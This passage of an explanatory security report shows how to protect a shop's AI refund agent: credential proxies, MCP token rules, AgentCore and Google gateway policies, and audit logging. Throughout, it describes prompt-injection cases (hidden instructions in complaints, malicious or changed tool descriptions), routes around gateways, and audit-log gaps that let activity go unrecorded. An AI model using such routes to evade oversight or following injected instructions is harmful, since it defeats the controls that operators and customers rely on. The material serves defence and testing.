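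The certificate protection doesn't cover the refund key either. Google stores keys for outside services in a vault called Agent Identity auth manager, and the agent uses its own identity to retrieve them. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate using API key with auth manager*, Google's Agent Development Kit fetches the key automatically and adds it to the tool request. The payment provider then receives an ordinary API key, with no certificate to check. Anyone who copies the key after it leaves the vault can use it from anywhere.

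### A proxy that attaches the key

With a proxy, the agent's code never needs the refund key. The agent sends its request without the key to a gateway. The gateway checks that the agent is allowed to make the call, attaches the key, forwards the request to the payment provider and returns the response.

AgentCore's gateway can attach a tool's credentials to requests without exposing them to the agent's code. A set-up guide on Tessl, a third-party registry, recommends the gateway as the default for most tools for this reason. AWS lets customers place an API key in a request header or in the web address. The header is safer because servers routinely log addresses. For older services that require a username and password, AWS shows how customers can run their own code at the gateway to fetch and attach them. But the gateway can also forward the caller's own token unchanged, which AWS calls token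 passthrough. In that case, the caller already holds a credential that the tool accepts.

How widely to use proxies is disputed. In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an internet standards proposal that expired in September 2026, Hartman (2026) prefers to give the agent a token that lasts seconds or minutes and is bound to a key only the agent holds. The agent can then call services directly. A proxy adds delay, can become a bottleneck, and stops every agent if it fails. Posta, who develops such a proxy commercially, argues that companies should use one by default, because most outside services don't check whether a token is bound to its holder.

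Their advice for the refund key is the same. The payment provider accepts only a permanent key, and Hartman also recommends a proxy for services that can't issue short-lived tokens. His proposal includes a third method, giving the agent the permanent key and cancelling it afterwards, but he advises against this for new systems. If the cancellation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely.

A proxy is also a bigger target for thieves. Hartman cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. Attackers added credential-stealing code to its software packages and took an estimated 300 GB of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. The code also searched the machines it ran on for other passwords and keys, so these figures aren't limited to credentials stored in the gateway. Posta acknowledges that his design creates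 a database of every user's tokens for outside services. To protect the tokens, he would encrypt them so that the component storing them can't decrypt them by itself. Hartman would also separate the component that approves requests from the one that handles credentials.

The agent must also have no way around the proxy. If an old settings file still contains the refund key, an agent that can reach the payment provider directly could use that key without being checked at the gateway. Hartman recommends blocking direct connections at the network level and checking the provider's records for calls that bypassed the proxy.

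Even when a credential proxy works as designed, the agent can still request the wrong refund. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write their own commands to operate business software. In their ServiceNow trials with one model, 97.3% of the agent's tool calls used the same command to send web requests. Blocking other commands would have changed little, and blocking that one would just have led the agent to write a short script instead. The researchers, who work at ServiceNow, therefore treat the credential as the main point of control. They recommend accounts limited by role, with read-only access for agents that only look things up. They also propose a proxy, but their test system let the agent read its credentials, and they did not test any attacks.

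The shop should therefore ask its payment provider for a key that can issue refunds but can't, for example, change the bank account that receives the shop's money. If the provider offers only a key with full access, the gateway has to block every request except permitted refunds.

### Renewing and withdrawing the key

Since 1 June 2026, AgentCore customers can use secrets they already keep in AWS Secrets Manager, with their own encryption keys, access rules and automatic rotation. Before this change, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets* (2026), AgentCore created and managed the stored secrets itself. Regular rotation limits how long a stolen key remains useful, but storing a new refund key doesn't disable the old one unless the payment provider also cancels it.

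AgentCore can also store refresh tokens and use them to renew a user's access without asking the user again. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it lasts longer. Posta notes that a newer method, in which an administrator approves access for everyone, removes the approval page but still requires storing tokens.

Google's auth manager lets a company revoke the access that users have granted to an agent. If the company deletes the agent, the permissions granted to its identity remain as inactive entries until an administrator removes them. A replacement agent doesn't inherit them, even with the same name and code, because Google gives it a new identity.

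A revoked credential may also keep working at some services for a time. Hartman warns that services may cache an earlier decision to accept a token, so he recommends very short token lifetimes. To confirm that the old refund key no longer works, a tester has to present it directly to the payment provider, because a refusal from the agent or gateway shows only that this route is closed.

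## Documented tool controls: registration, approval and checks on each call

Storing the shop's refund key securely doesn't control how the refund tool uses it. Someone has to decide whether to give the agent that tool, write the instructions for when the model should use it, and decide whether the model's request is checked before a refund is issued. Different people may do these jobs, and the vendors' documents divide the work between them in different ways.

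### What the model reads about a tool

A registered tool usually has a name, a description, an input format and a credential. The model reads the first three to choose a tool and fill in its fields, but it doesn't need the credential.

The description therefore works as part of the agent's instructions, whoever wrote it. Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool from a courier company. The description only needs to state that the tool returns a parcel's location, but a dishonest courier could add an instruction to send the customer's email address and recent orders with every request, and the model might well comply. The model reads the descriptions of all its tools together, so the courier's text can also change how it uses the refund tool, even if the agent never calls the tracking tool.

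Tool descriptions can also be wrong by accident. If a developer writes "looks up a refund" in the description of a tool that issues refunds, the model may pay customers who only asked about their refund's status. A reviewer who reads only the description won't notice the mistake, so someone has to read the code or call the tool in a test account.

### MCP and its authorisation rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tools from different suppliers a common interface. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client, part of the agent's software, connects to it. The client fetches the list of tools and relays calls and results between the model and the server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). When the project behind the standard released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model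 Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for servers that clients reach over the web, but authorisation is optional in this version, so a server with no access check can still conform to the standard. Servers that communicate with the client as local programs should not follow these rules. They take their credentials from the environment, where many frameworks already encourage developers to leave unencrypted keys.

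If a web-based server does use authorisation, the main rules concern access tokens:

- When the client requests a token, it must name the server that it wants to use.
- The server must check that the token names it as the intended recipient.
- The server must reject tokens meant for other services, and must not pass the client's token on. If it calls another service, it needs a separate token for that.

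These rules should keep the courier from using the agent's token at the payment provider. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding a token to one server works only if the service issuing the token supports it. AgentCore's token passthrough option seems to conflict with the ban on forwarding tokens, since AWS describes the gateway as an MCP server. A tester who finds passthrough enabled should check which other services accept that token.

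Each token carries permissions called scopes. The client should request only the scopes it needs, and the server should specify which ones those are. If the server doesn't, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When a later call needs more scopes, the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new ones. An agent that starts a job by reading orders could therefore finish it with a token that also lets it pay refunds.

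The specification also addresses the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers pass requests to an outside service under a single fixed client ID, so the service can't tell the server's clients apart. Another client, perhaps an attacker's, could then use the approval a user gave to the first. The server must therefore ask the user to consent to each client that registers with it dynamically.

### What can change after approval

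These rules cover who may call a server, but not whether its descriptions are true or stay the same. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list of tools may change over time. A server that offers change notices "should" send one when the list changes, a weaker requirement than "must", and only subscribed clients receive it. If the shop approves the courier's tool on Monday, the agent could read a different description on Tuesday.

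Practical DevSecOps, a training company, uses the term "rug pull" for a malicious server changing its tools after installation. It recommends pinning each server to a fixed version, checking signatures and blocking servers that aren't on an approved list. Pinning works for software that a company runs itself. If an outside provider runs the server, the provider can change a tool's description, or the code behind an unchanged description, at any time. The company can save the approved descriptions and compare them with those the agent receives later, but this detects only changes to the text.

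The comparison has to use the agent's credentials, because a server may list different tools for callers with different permissions. An administrator who checks the list under her own account might not see the same tools as the agent.

Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Clients that combine tools from several servers should add a prefix to each tool's name, and shouldn't take it from the server's name, which may not be unique either. Tools can also carry annotations, which are optional notes about their behaviour. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

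Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call and should see its inputs first. No one is awake to do this for the overnight refund agent. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Hadarean and Tristan warn that even during the day, people who have to approve too many requests can develop approval fatigue. They would reserve human approval for critical operations and use automatic rules for the rest.

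### Who may add a tool

In Copilot Studio, makers choose the tools and add MCP servers as connectors. Administrators limit the choice through data policies, which sort connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups. An agent can't use a blocked connector or combine business connectors with non-business ones. An administrator could therefore keep the courier's connector out of any agent that handles payments. But these policies govern access to connectors and don't check what each call does, so once the payment connector is available, they don't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one.

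Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes Agent Registry as a library of approved agents and tools, including MCP servers from other companies. By default, Google's gateway blocks any remote server, agent or tool that isn't in the registry, though a company can choose to allow unregistered servers and tools. An agent can use a registered service only if an administrator has also given that agent permission.

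On AgentCore, a developer registers a tool by adding it to a gateway. In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the same person creates the gateway, registers a refund tool and writes the rule that limits it. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AWS's March announcement of the policy service, suggests a different division of work, in which security teams set the rules without changing the agent's code. A company gets that separation only if it gives the two jobs to different accounts. If the developer can edit the rule, it still limits the model but not the developer or anyone who steals the developer's password.

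### How AgentCore Policy decides a call

AgentCore Policy checks each call at the gateway, using rules written in Cedar. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund from the request to the decision. The caller's sign-in token contains the ID "user-123" and the username "refund-agent". The model's request names the refund tool, order 12345 and an amount of $450. From these, the gateway builds a question with four parts:

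- The principal is the caller, user-123, with the username and other details from the token attached as tags.
- The action is the refund tool.
- The resource is the gateway itself.
- The context contains the tool's inputs, here the order number and the amount.

The rule permits "refund-agent" to issue refunds below $500, and Cedar combines it with any other rules as follows:

call allowed = at least one permit rule matches AND no forbid rule matches

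If this is the only rule on the gateway, these are the results:

| Caller | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | Refund $450 | Allowed | The permit rule matches |
| refund-agent | Refund $500 | Refused | 500 is not below 500 |
| Another user | Refund $450 | Refused | The username doesn't match |
| refund-agent | Send an email | Refused | No rule permits this tool |
| refund-agent | Refund $450 on a stranger's order | Allowed | The rule ignores the order number |

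The gateway blocks email without needing a rule that forbids it. It also leaves any tool that the rules never allow out of the agent's tool list, so the model doesn't try the email tool by mistake. If an attacker's text mentions the tool anyway, the gateway still refuses the call.

A refund on someone else's order is harder to prevent. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can check the caller's identity and the tool's inputs. It can't look up who placed an order or read the conversation that led to the request, so the refund tool itself has to check who placed the order.

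These two kinds of information also deserve different degrees of trust. Hadarean and Tristan point out that the model can't alter the identity in the sign-in token, but it does supply the tool's inputs. A rule in one of their examples refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and takes that date from the inputs. If a hidden instruction got the model to enter a recent date, the rule would let the refund through. To prevent this, the tool would have to look up the real date.

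The identity is useful only if it belongs to the person using the agent. A gateway that accepts AWS's own account credentials identifies the calling account and has no username tags to check. If the shop's agent calls the gateway under its execution role, requests from the junior employee and the team lead look the same, so Cedar rules can't give them different limits.

### What one broad permission does

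Default denial is useful only while the permit rules stay narrow. Suppose a developer tired of refused calls during testing adds a rule that lets every caller use every tool on the shop's gateway. The agent can now send email and refund $5,000. The $500 rule is still there, but it doesn't block the larger refund because it only permits small refunds and doesn't forbid others. Every caller will also be able to use any new tool as soon as someone registers it.

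To enforce the $500 limit, the shop should write a rule that forbids refunds of $500 or more. No permit rule can override it, but the broad rule would still allow access to all the other tools.

AWS also suggests using a single forbid rule as an emergency stop, which shuts off all the tools by blocking every action by every caller. But according to AWS's tutorial, the service rejects rules that don't name a specific gateway, and the sample emergency rule doesn't name one. A company should try its emergency rule on a test gateway before an emergency.

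AWS catches some overly broad rules. According to the tutorial, for example, the service rejects a rule that permits everything. The service also translates rules into mathematical formulas to check them for logical mistakes. In one of Hadarean and Tristan's examples, a rule permits a bulk discount if the customer orders at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. The same analysis can compare two versions of a rule. In another example, adding a condition to an exception permits the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version refused, even though the change looks like a restriction.

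By default, AWS rejects a new rule if this analysis finds a problem. A developer can switch to a mode that ignores those findings and checks only that the rule refers to real tools and fields. The analysis also can't detect a logically valid rule that differs from what the shop intended, such as a limit of $5,000 where someone meant $500.

The tutorial turns off sign-in at the gateway for simplicity, and its rule lets any caller issue refunds below $1,000. Anyone who can reach the gateway's address could therefore issue these refunds. AWS tells customers to require sign-in in production, but testers should look for live gateways that started as copies of the tutorial.

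### Log-only and enforcing modes

A company can test its rules on real traffic before they block anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two switches for log-only mode. One applies to a single rule, which AWS evaluates and records without letting it affect the decision. The other applies to the policy engine, the collection of rules attached to a gateway. With this switch on, the gateway records every decision without enforcing it.

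The engine's setting takes precedence, so the $500 rule can be marked active while the gateway lets a $5,000 refund through. This is easy to miss because the "status" field can be "ACTIVE" even for a log-only rule, as in AWS's sample listing. A tester should use a test account to send a call that the rules ought to refuse, and see whether the gateway refuses it.

AWS also counts the calls whose outcome would have changed if a log-only rule had been enforced. It treats a sustained zero as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. This helps avoid disruption, but it doesn't show that the rule would stop an attack, because a misspelled rule that never matches anything also produces a zero count.

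### Rules about earlier calls and suspicious text

Checking each call separately can miss problems other than repeated small refunds. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives examples in which every call would pass its own check, including an agent whose dozens of trades together exceed a risk limit, and one that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

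AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a newer type of rule that takes earlier calls into account. These rules can require a previous approval, limit the number of calls or keep a running total, over a period of up to 24 hours. The shop could use one to refuse further refunds once the total reaches $1,000.

However, the total covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session ID. AWS acknowledges that a new session starts a new count, so an attacker who can start new sessions could collect $1,000 from each. Even without an attacker, a shop that opens a session for each conversation would have no daily limit on refunds. A daily limit has to be set in the refund tool or at the payment provider.

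AWS records a call's response only after the call finishes, and advises customers to wait for that response before sending a call that depends on it. A total based on completed refunds might therefore miss several sent at the same moment. A tester can check this by sending several small refunds at once.

Since June 2026, rules can also use the results of content checks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says these checks examine the inputs of calls and the outputs of authorised actions for signs of prompt injection and sensitive data. The checks produce a confidence score, and the AWS customer sets the score at which the gateway blocks a call. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more requests from honest shoppers. The shop could use such a check to catch a suspicious complaint, but the $500 ceiling shouldn't depend on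 it.

### Google's Agent Gateway

Google's gateway also blocks calls by default, but its basic rules concern destinations rather than amounts. An administrator attaches allow and deny policies to entries in Agent Registry. Identity-Aware Proxy, Google's service for checking identity and permissions, enforces them when an agent makes a call. The shop could use one policy to let the refund agent, but not the order-lookup agent, reach the payment provider's server.

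With MCP traffic, the gateway can read the request and apply rules to individual tools, based on a tool's name or on whether it can change data. The shop could let an agent use only the payment server's read-only tools. If the tool's author supplied the read-only label, it is only as reliable as that author. For other web traffic, the gateway can control the destination but can't identify which tool the agent is using.

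The overview doesn't describe a built-in rule for refund size. The shop could keep its $500 limit in the refund tool, or connect the gateway to a custom authorisation service, which Google supports.

Google's equivalent of log-only mode, called dry-run, records agents' calls without restricting them. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* recommends starting in this mode, registering all the services, writing the policies and only then enforcing them.

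At the gateway, Identity-Aware Proxy covers calls from agents to tools but not calls from clients to agents, so a separate control must determine who can use the refund agent. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* says Identity-Aware Proxy for agents was still in preview when Google introduced the gateway. It also lists a future type of policy that could require human approval for sensitive actions.

### Calls that go around the gateway, and harmful calls that pass

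Hadarean and Tristan write that AWS's gateway controls the tool traffic routed through it, and they describe it as a checkpoint that the model "can't circumvent". However, calls to a tool that runs as a function inside the agent's own code bypass the gateway, as do direct calls made with a leftover copy of the refund key.

Google's managed services for running agents automatically send traffic through its gateway, and an organisation can restrict them to approved gateways. However, Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* covers only agents "configured to use the gateway". On either platform, a tester should list all of an agent's tools and network connections, then try to reach the payment provider without going through the gateway.

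A call that goes through the gateway can satisfy every rule and still carry out a theft, such as a $450 refund that the agent issues because of an instruction hidden in a complaint. Calls that are individually permitted can also do harm in combination, as when the agent reads a customer's record and then emails the customer's address to a stranger.

Google offers optional Semantic Governance policies against what it calls "toxic combinations" of tools. On AgentCore, the shop could use a temporal rule to forbid email after the agent has read a customer record, but then the agent couldn't write to customers about their own orders. It would be better to have the email tool accept an order number and look up the recipient, so that the model no longer chooses the address. The tool would still have to confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

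## Documented logging: what the record shows about an agent's actions

Suppose the shop's agent reads a complaint about the broken $40 kettle and refunds $480. The gateway's rules allowed the call, so nobody notices until an accountant finds the payment a month later. To work out what happened, an investigator needs seven facts:

- Who asked: an employee, a customer or the overnight timer.
- Which agent acted, and which version, because a maker may have edited it since.
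- What text the model had read, including the complaint and the results of earlier tool calls.
- Which tool the model chose and what inputs it supplied, here the order number and the amount.
- Whose credential the tool used.
- Which rule allowed the call.
- What changed in the target system, here the payment provider's own entry for the refund.

The last fact comes from the payment provider, and the investigator has to connect it to the platform's logs. This is easy if both systems store the same request ID. Otherwise she has to match entries by time and amount.

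Three of the platforms document their logging as follows:

| | Copilot Studio with Purview | AgentCore with CloudTrail and CloudWatch | Google's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Changes to agents; most chats with signed-in users | Creation of agents and gateways; hosting logs; metrics | Changes to settings |
| Off by default | Records of non-Microsoft AI applications | Individual gateway calls and code runs; gateway logs; traces | Records of sessions and code runs |
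| Extra charge | For non-Microsoft AI applications | For records of individual calls | Ordinary logging charges |
| How long records last | 180 days by default, up to 365 with an E5 licence | Depends on the customer's storage | Depends on the customer's storage |
| Text of prompts and results | Kept apart from the audit record | Tool inputs and results redacted in CloudTrail | In the Gemini Enterprise app, only if the customer turns it on |

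### Copilot Studio, Purview and Defender

Copilot Studio sends its audit records to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service. When a user talks to an agent, the record identifies the user, the agent and the time. According to Microsoft, Purview's common fields also include the agent's version and references to the files and emails the agent opened. One field shows whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in any of them. Even if that field is negative, a file or email may contain an injection that the detector missed.

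None of these common fields holds a tool's inputs, so the investigator may have to get the $480 figure from the conversation or the payment provider. The audit record contains only an ID for the conversation transcript, and Microsoft stores the text separately. Another Purview tool may be able to retrieve the text, but not if the company has set the text's retention period to zero days.

Some Copilot Studio conversations leave no audit record. Microsoft excludes some channels, and Copilot Studio records audit events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, reports that chats without a sign-in don't produce an interaction event. This affects, for example, a shop whose website lets customers chat anonymously. Application Insights, a separate monitoring service, can record such conversations, but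 anyone who can edit the agent can turn it off.

Purview should record that change too, but Datadog found in August 2025 that it didn't. It was missing records of four documented events: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its Application Insights settings, sharing and publication. An editor could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off Application Insights, published the agent and questioned it anonymously, all without leaving the expected records. Microsoft rated the problem "Important" and fixed it by early October. But in later tests, Datadog found that the authentication and Application Insights events appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce this. A tester can check by changing both settings on a test agent and searching Purview a day later, which is how long Datadog waited.

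Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default, but the period depends on the licence and settings. Topedia's blog post *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* gives a limit of 365 days for administrative events with an E5 licence, one of Microsoft's more expensive plans.

Microsoft publishes ready-made searches that run in its security product, Defender. They look for published agents that use maker credentials, agents that contain passwords or keys, and agents that let the model choose an email's recipient. These searches can find the shop's risky agents before anything goes wrong, but they won't help explain a particular refund because they examine how an agent is set up.

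### AgentCore, CloudTrail and CloudWatch

AWS splits the record of an agent's actions between its audit log, CloudTrail, and its monitoring service, CloudWatch. By default, CloudTrail records that someone created a gateway but not the calls that pass through it. To record those calls, a customer has to turn on data events, which cost extra and don't appear in CloudTrail's standard event history.

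AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* includes a sample record of a successful call, dated July 2025. It shows the tool's name, the subject of the caller's token and the IDs of requests that the gateway sent onward. AWS redacts the tool's inputs and results, so the shop's record would show that someone used the refund tool but not that the refund was $480. The record lists the caller's AWS account as "anonymous", so the investigator has to identify the caller from the token. If the agent signed in to the gateway as itself, the token identifies the agent, not the employee.

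CloudWatch can fill some of these gaps if someone has set it up. According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, agents hosted on AgentCore get a log automatically, but gateways don't. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* shows that a gateway provides only metrics by default. These are counts and timings, which might show a rise in requests but not an incorrect refund. Once the customer chooses a destination for the gateway's logs, they include the start and end of each request and errors such as a missing authorisation header, according to AWS's *AgentCore provided gateway metrics and logs*.

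The shop's developers can find out what the model read only if they added monitoring software to the agent's code before the incident. AWS supports this for several common agent frameworks. The software produces a trace, which is a step-by-step record of one request. How much of the complaint appears in the trace depends on what the framework records.

The ordinary gateway log may not show which rule allowed the refund. AWS reports policy results in metrics and, if the customer has turned on tracing for the gateway, in traces. In Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, the log entries for calls the policy would have allowed looked identical to those for calls it would have refused, because log-only mode let both through. When the gateway enforced the policy, the entry for a refused call listed the policy as the reason. A shop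 that tests its $500 rule in log-only mode therefore needs tracing to see which individual refunds the rule would have stopped.

### Google's platform

Google Cloud always logs changes to settings, but customers have to turn on Data Access logs, which cover the use of data. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* classifies starting a session, adding an event to it and running code in a sandbox as Data Access operations. By default, then, the shop would have a record of an administrator changing a Semantic Governance policy but not of the session that led to the refund.

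The division is less obvious for an agent's memories, the information it keeps between conversations. Creating a memory is recorded in the log that is always on, but retrieving one counts as data access. If an attacker's instruction entered the agent's memory in March and caused a refund in April, the default logs would record only the creation of the memory in March.

The investigator also needs permission to read the logs. Google's ordinary Logs Viewer role doesn't cover Data Access logs in their default location, so the shop should arrange access before an incident.

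The Gemini Enterprise app, where employees use Google's assistant and other agents, has its own usage log, which an administrator has to turn on. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* marks each field as sensitive or not. The agent's ID and the names of documents found in a search are not sensitive, so Google logs them once the usage log is on. Google replaces the text of prompts and answers with "<elided>" unless a further setting is also on. Without that setting, the investigator could learn that the assistant had found the complaint but not what the complaint said.

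If the assistant hands the work to a specialised agent, the model field doesn't identify the model that agent used. If the specialised agent does all the work, the field is empty.

### When the log names the wrong person

If the refund tool uses maker credentials, the payment provider will probably record that the team lead issued the $480 refund, even if he was away at the time. The investigator then has to match the payment with Purview's record of the junior employee's conversation. If several people were using the agent at the time, she may not be able to tell whose request led to the refund.

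If an agent uses a junior employee's credentials and a hidden instruction causes it to issue a refund, the payment provider may record that the employee issued it, with no sign of the agent. AWS advises against giving agents a person's credentials because readers of the logs then can't tell the agent's actions from the person's. It also advises against sharing one service account among several agents because that makes their actions harder to tell apart.

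Actions taken through a shared execution role are logged under the role's name rather than the user's. Teleport, which sells a product to fix this, describes the problem for tools that run on Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code. It says that, by default, a Lambda function can identify AgentCore as its caller but not the person behind the request. If the shop's refund tool worked this way, every employee's refunds would appear under the same role.

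AgentCore's code interpreter, a tool that runs code written by the agent, has a more serious version of the problem. Code running there can obtain the execution role's temporary credentials. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that if someone uses stolen credentials elsewhere, CloudTrail attributes the calls to the interpreter's role. The thief's activity can then look like the agent's normal work.

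BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a related gap in what AWS logs when someone runs code in the interpreter. CloudTrail doesn't record these runs by default. With data events on, it records who started a run, when and from which address, but not the code. If the company had already turned on data events, an investigator who finds suspicious activity under the interpreter's role can look for people who used the interpreter shortly before.

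AWS told Sonrai that access to the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for limiting the role. AWS then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code or person inside the virtual machine can obtain the credentials. But limiting the role doesn't solve the attribution problem, because CloudTrail would still record the role's name.

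Companies can at least watch for unusual use of an agent's role. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* describes an alert that goes off the first time an AgentCore role calls a service outside its normal set. The alert would also go off when a developer legitimately gives the agent a new job, so someone has to investigate each one.

A better log entry identifies both the agent and the user. AWS documents an agent whose users share a role. The agent attaches each user's ID to the role's session, and CloudTrail then records the ID with every action, including the agent's calls to other AWS services. This works only if the role's settings allow the agent to attach the ID. Google's agent identities offer something similar, and Google Cloud says its audit logs record both the agent and the user who delegated the task.

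An on-behalf-of token can carry the names of the agent and the employee to an outside service, but the service has to save them. The shop's API key carries neither name, but the refund tool could write the agent's name, the employee's ID and the conversation ID in the payment reference field. Ordinary code, not the model, should fill in these values from the signed-in session.

On Agentforce and ServiceNow, a tester should trigger one small refund under the user's identity and another under the agent's own account, then check which name appears for each refund in the platform's log and in the payment provider's records.

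### Personal data and secrets in the logs

Even an entry with both names doesn't show why the agent paid $480. To find out, the investigator needs the text of the complaint, which may include the customer's address and phone number. Tool results can contain more, such as a full order history. If the shop logs everything, it creates a second copy of its customer records, which different people may be allowed to read.

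The vendors' privacy settings reduce this risk by removing evidence. If the shop sets retention to zero days in Purview or omits prompts in Gemini Enterprise, it may lose its only copy of the hidden instruction. Microsoft also lets companies search prompts and responses for sensitive information, which could help the shop decide which conversations need tighter protection.

Logs can also contain working credentials. When BeyondTrust turned on detailed logs for the code interpreter, AWS recorded both the submitted code and its output. That output included the execution role's credentials, so anyone who could read the log could have used them until they expired. Leaving the detailed log off isn't a good answer, because BeyondTrust needed it to see what the code had done. It's safer to remove credentials before storing the output and to restrict who can read the rest. Google, for example, lets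 customers hide individual fields or send sensitive logs to a separate project with fewer readers.

The shop could keep a short record of each refund (the user, agent, order number, amount and rule) for as long as a customer or bank might dispute the payment. It could delete the full conversations sooner and let only a few investigators read them. But if the accountant checks refunds once a month, deleting conversations after a week would destroy the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

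## Source-code evidence from open-source platforms

If the shop builds its agent on open-source software, it can read the code to see whether a documented check exists. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Hu Wei's study of 70 agent projects, does this on a larger scale and gives a rough idea of which safeguards such software includes.

### Seventy agent projects

Hu Wei found the projects by searching GitHub and similar sites for phrases such as "AI agent", "agent framework" and "vibe coding", and following references between projects. To be included, a project normally needed more than about 500 lines of code, recent development, and at least one working part beyond a simple call to a model. The list closed on 23 March 2026.

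AI agents helped navigate the code and pointed out relevant files. Human researchers checked those files and classified each project. They then reviewed 15 of the projects again, with 94% initial agreement on the individual entries.

The most common way to add tools, found in 24 projects, was an explicit registry, where a developer's code adds each tool to a list. Ten projects relied mainly on MCP, and eight had a fixed set of tools written into the program.

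Of the projects, 17% ran tools directly on the host machine with no isolation. Another 45% used a separate process, 31% used containers, and 7% used WebAssembly, a format that can restrict a program to the abilities its host grants it.

Records of what agents did were weaker. The study found no record of security events in 40% of the projects and basic text logs in 35%, so in three quarters of the projects, someone investigating the $480 refund would have a basic text log at best. Another 20% kept structured records of details such as the user, the action and the time, and 5% kept records designed to reveal later tampering.

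The study describes approval as ranging from none, to a one-off confirmation, to rules set in advance, but gives no percentages. It found a policy engine, which checks actions against rules, in every project with container isolation and in 23% of those without it.

### How far to trust the percentages

Some of these percentages can't be exact, since 5% of 70 projects is 3.5 and 35% is 24.5. The study also reports that 89% of the projects combine isolation with structured safety controls, but its table gives only 83% for all forms of isolation together, and 31% for containers. The broad ranking of the audit categories is probably sound, but differences of a few percentage points aren't reliable.

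The sample also isn't representative of the field. Following references tends to turn up related projects, and 16 of the 70 are variants of OpenClaw or related to it. The list doesn't include n8n, Langflow or Flowise, three self-hosted platforms that companies use to build agents. Each project also counts once, however many people run it. The shop therefore can't use the 40% figure to estimate how likely its own platform is to lack an audit trail.

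Using AI to help read the source code affects the "none" categories most, because a researcher who checks only the files an AI agent cites will miss any audit log the agent overlooked.

A safeguard in the code may also be switched off in practice. The study's "Enterprise" label for OpenClaw's safety design can therefore be correct even if, as the IBM penetration testers reported, OpenClaw typically runs with all the privileges of the host machine's user.

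### Shared secrets on Agentverse

*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examines Agentverse, a cloud service from Fetch.ai with a registry of more than 36,000 agents. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha catalogued the platform's 204 documented API endpoints, tested each category of endpoint with a real access key, and read the source code of its development kit. They list 62 missing capabilities, eight of them in security and governance.

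Most seriously for the shop, Agentverse secrets belong to an account rather than to an agent. If the shop ran its order-lookup agent and its refund agent under one account, both would have access to the payment key. On AgentCore, by contrast, a customer can write policies that deny the order-lookup agent access to that key. Agentverse also has no separate permissions for each agent. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, which lets others verify which agent they are dealing with but doesn't limit what the agent may do.

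Dey and Viradecha also report that Agentverse has no sandbox between agents and no lasting record of their actions beyond a short rolling log. The sandbox claim is harder to establish from outside, because a customer can see from the API that agents share secrets, but not necessarily how Fetch.ai separates running programs on its servers. The paper describes no attempt to cross from one agent to another. It covers one platform at one moment, when many of the documented endpoints weren't working yet.

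### Who can use a stored credential in n8n

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows, including AI agents, out of steps called nodes. Suppose the shop hosts it on its own server, and the team lead saves the payment key there for a refund workflow. The junior employee has an account on the same server with the basic role of Member.

Until March 2026, a flaw in n8n let any Member run a workflow with another user's generic web credential, such as an API key sent in a request header, and obtain that credential in plain text. NVD's *CVE-2026-33663 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of disclosed flaws, describes two gaps in n8n's checks. One part of n8n looked up credentials by name without checking who owned them, and a second check that should have caught this skipped generic web credentials. Credentials for services that n8n supports directly, such as Slack, weren't at risk.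 n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.27, 2.13.3 and 2.14.1.

Only the free Community Edition had this problem, because the Enterprise Edition has further permission checks on creating and running workflows. The free edition also offers fewer ways to separate staff. According to n8n's *Set permissions and roles (RBAC)*, every edition has the Owner and Member roles, but projects, which group workflows and credentials for a team, require a paid plan, and custom roles require Enterprise. n8n's *Compare editions* also lists single sign-on, external secret stores and log streaming as paid features. Without log streaming, the shop has to set up its own way to copy records off the server, because an intruder there could delete them.

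Paying users still face some flaws of this type. Corgea's *n8n* describes a later one that affected servers where someone had shared a workflow with a Member as an editor. Some API endpoints only partly checked who owned a credential, so that editor could use other people's credentials.

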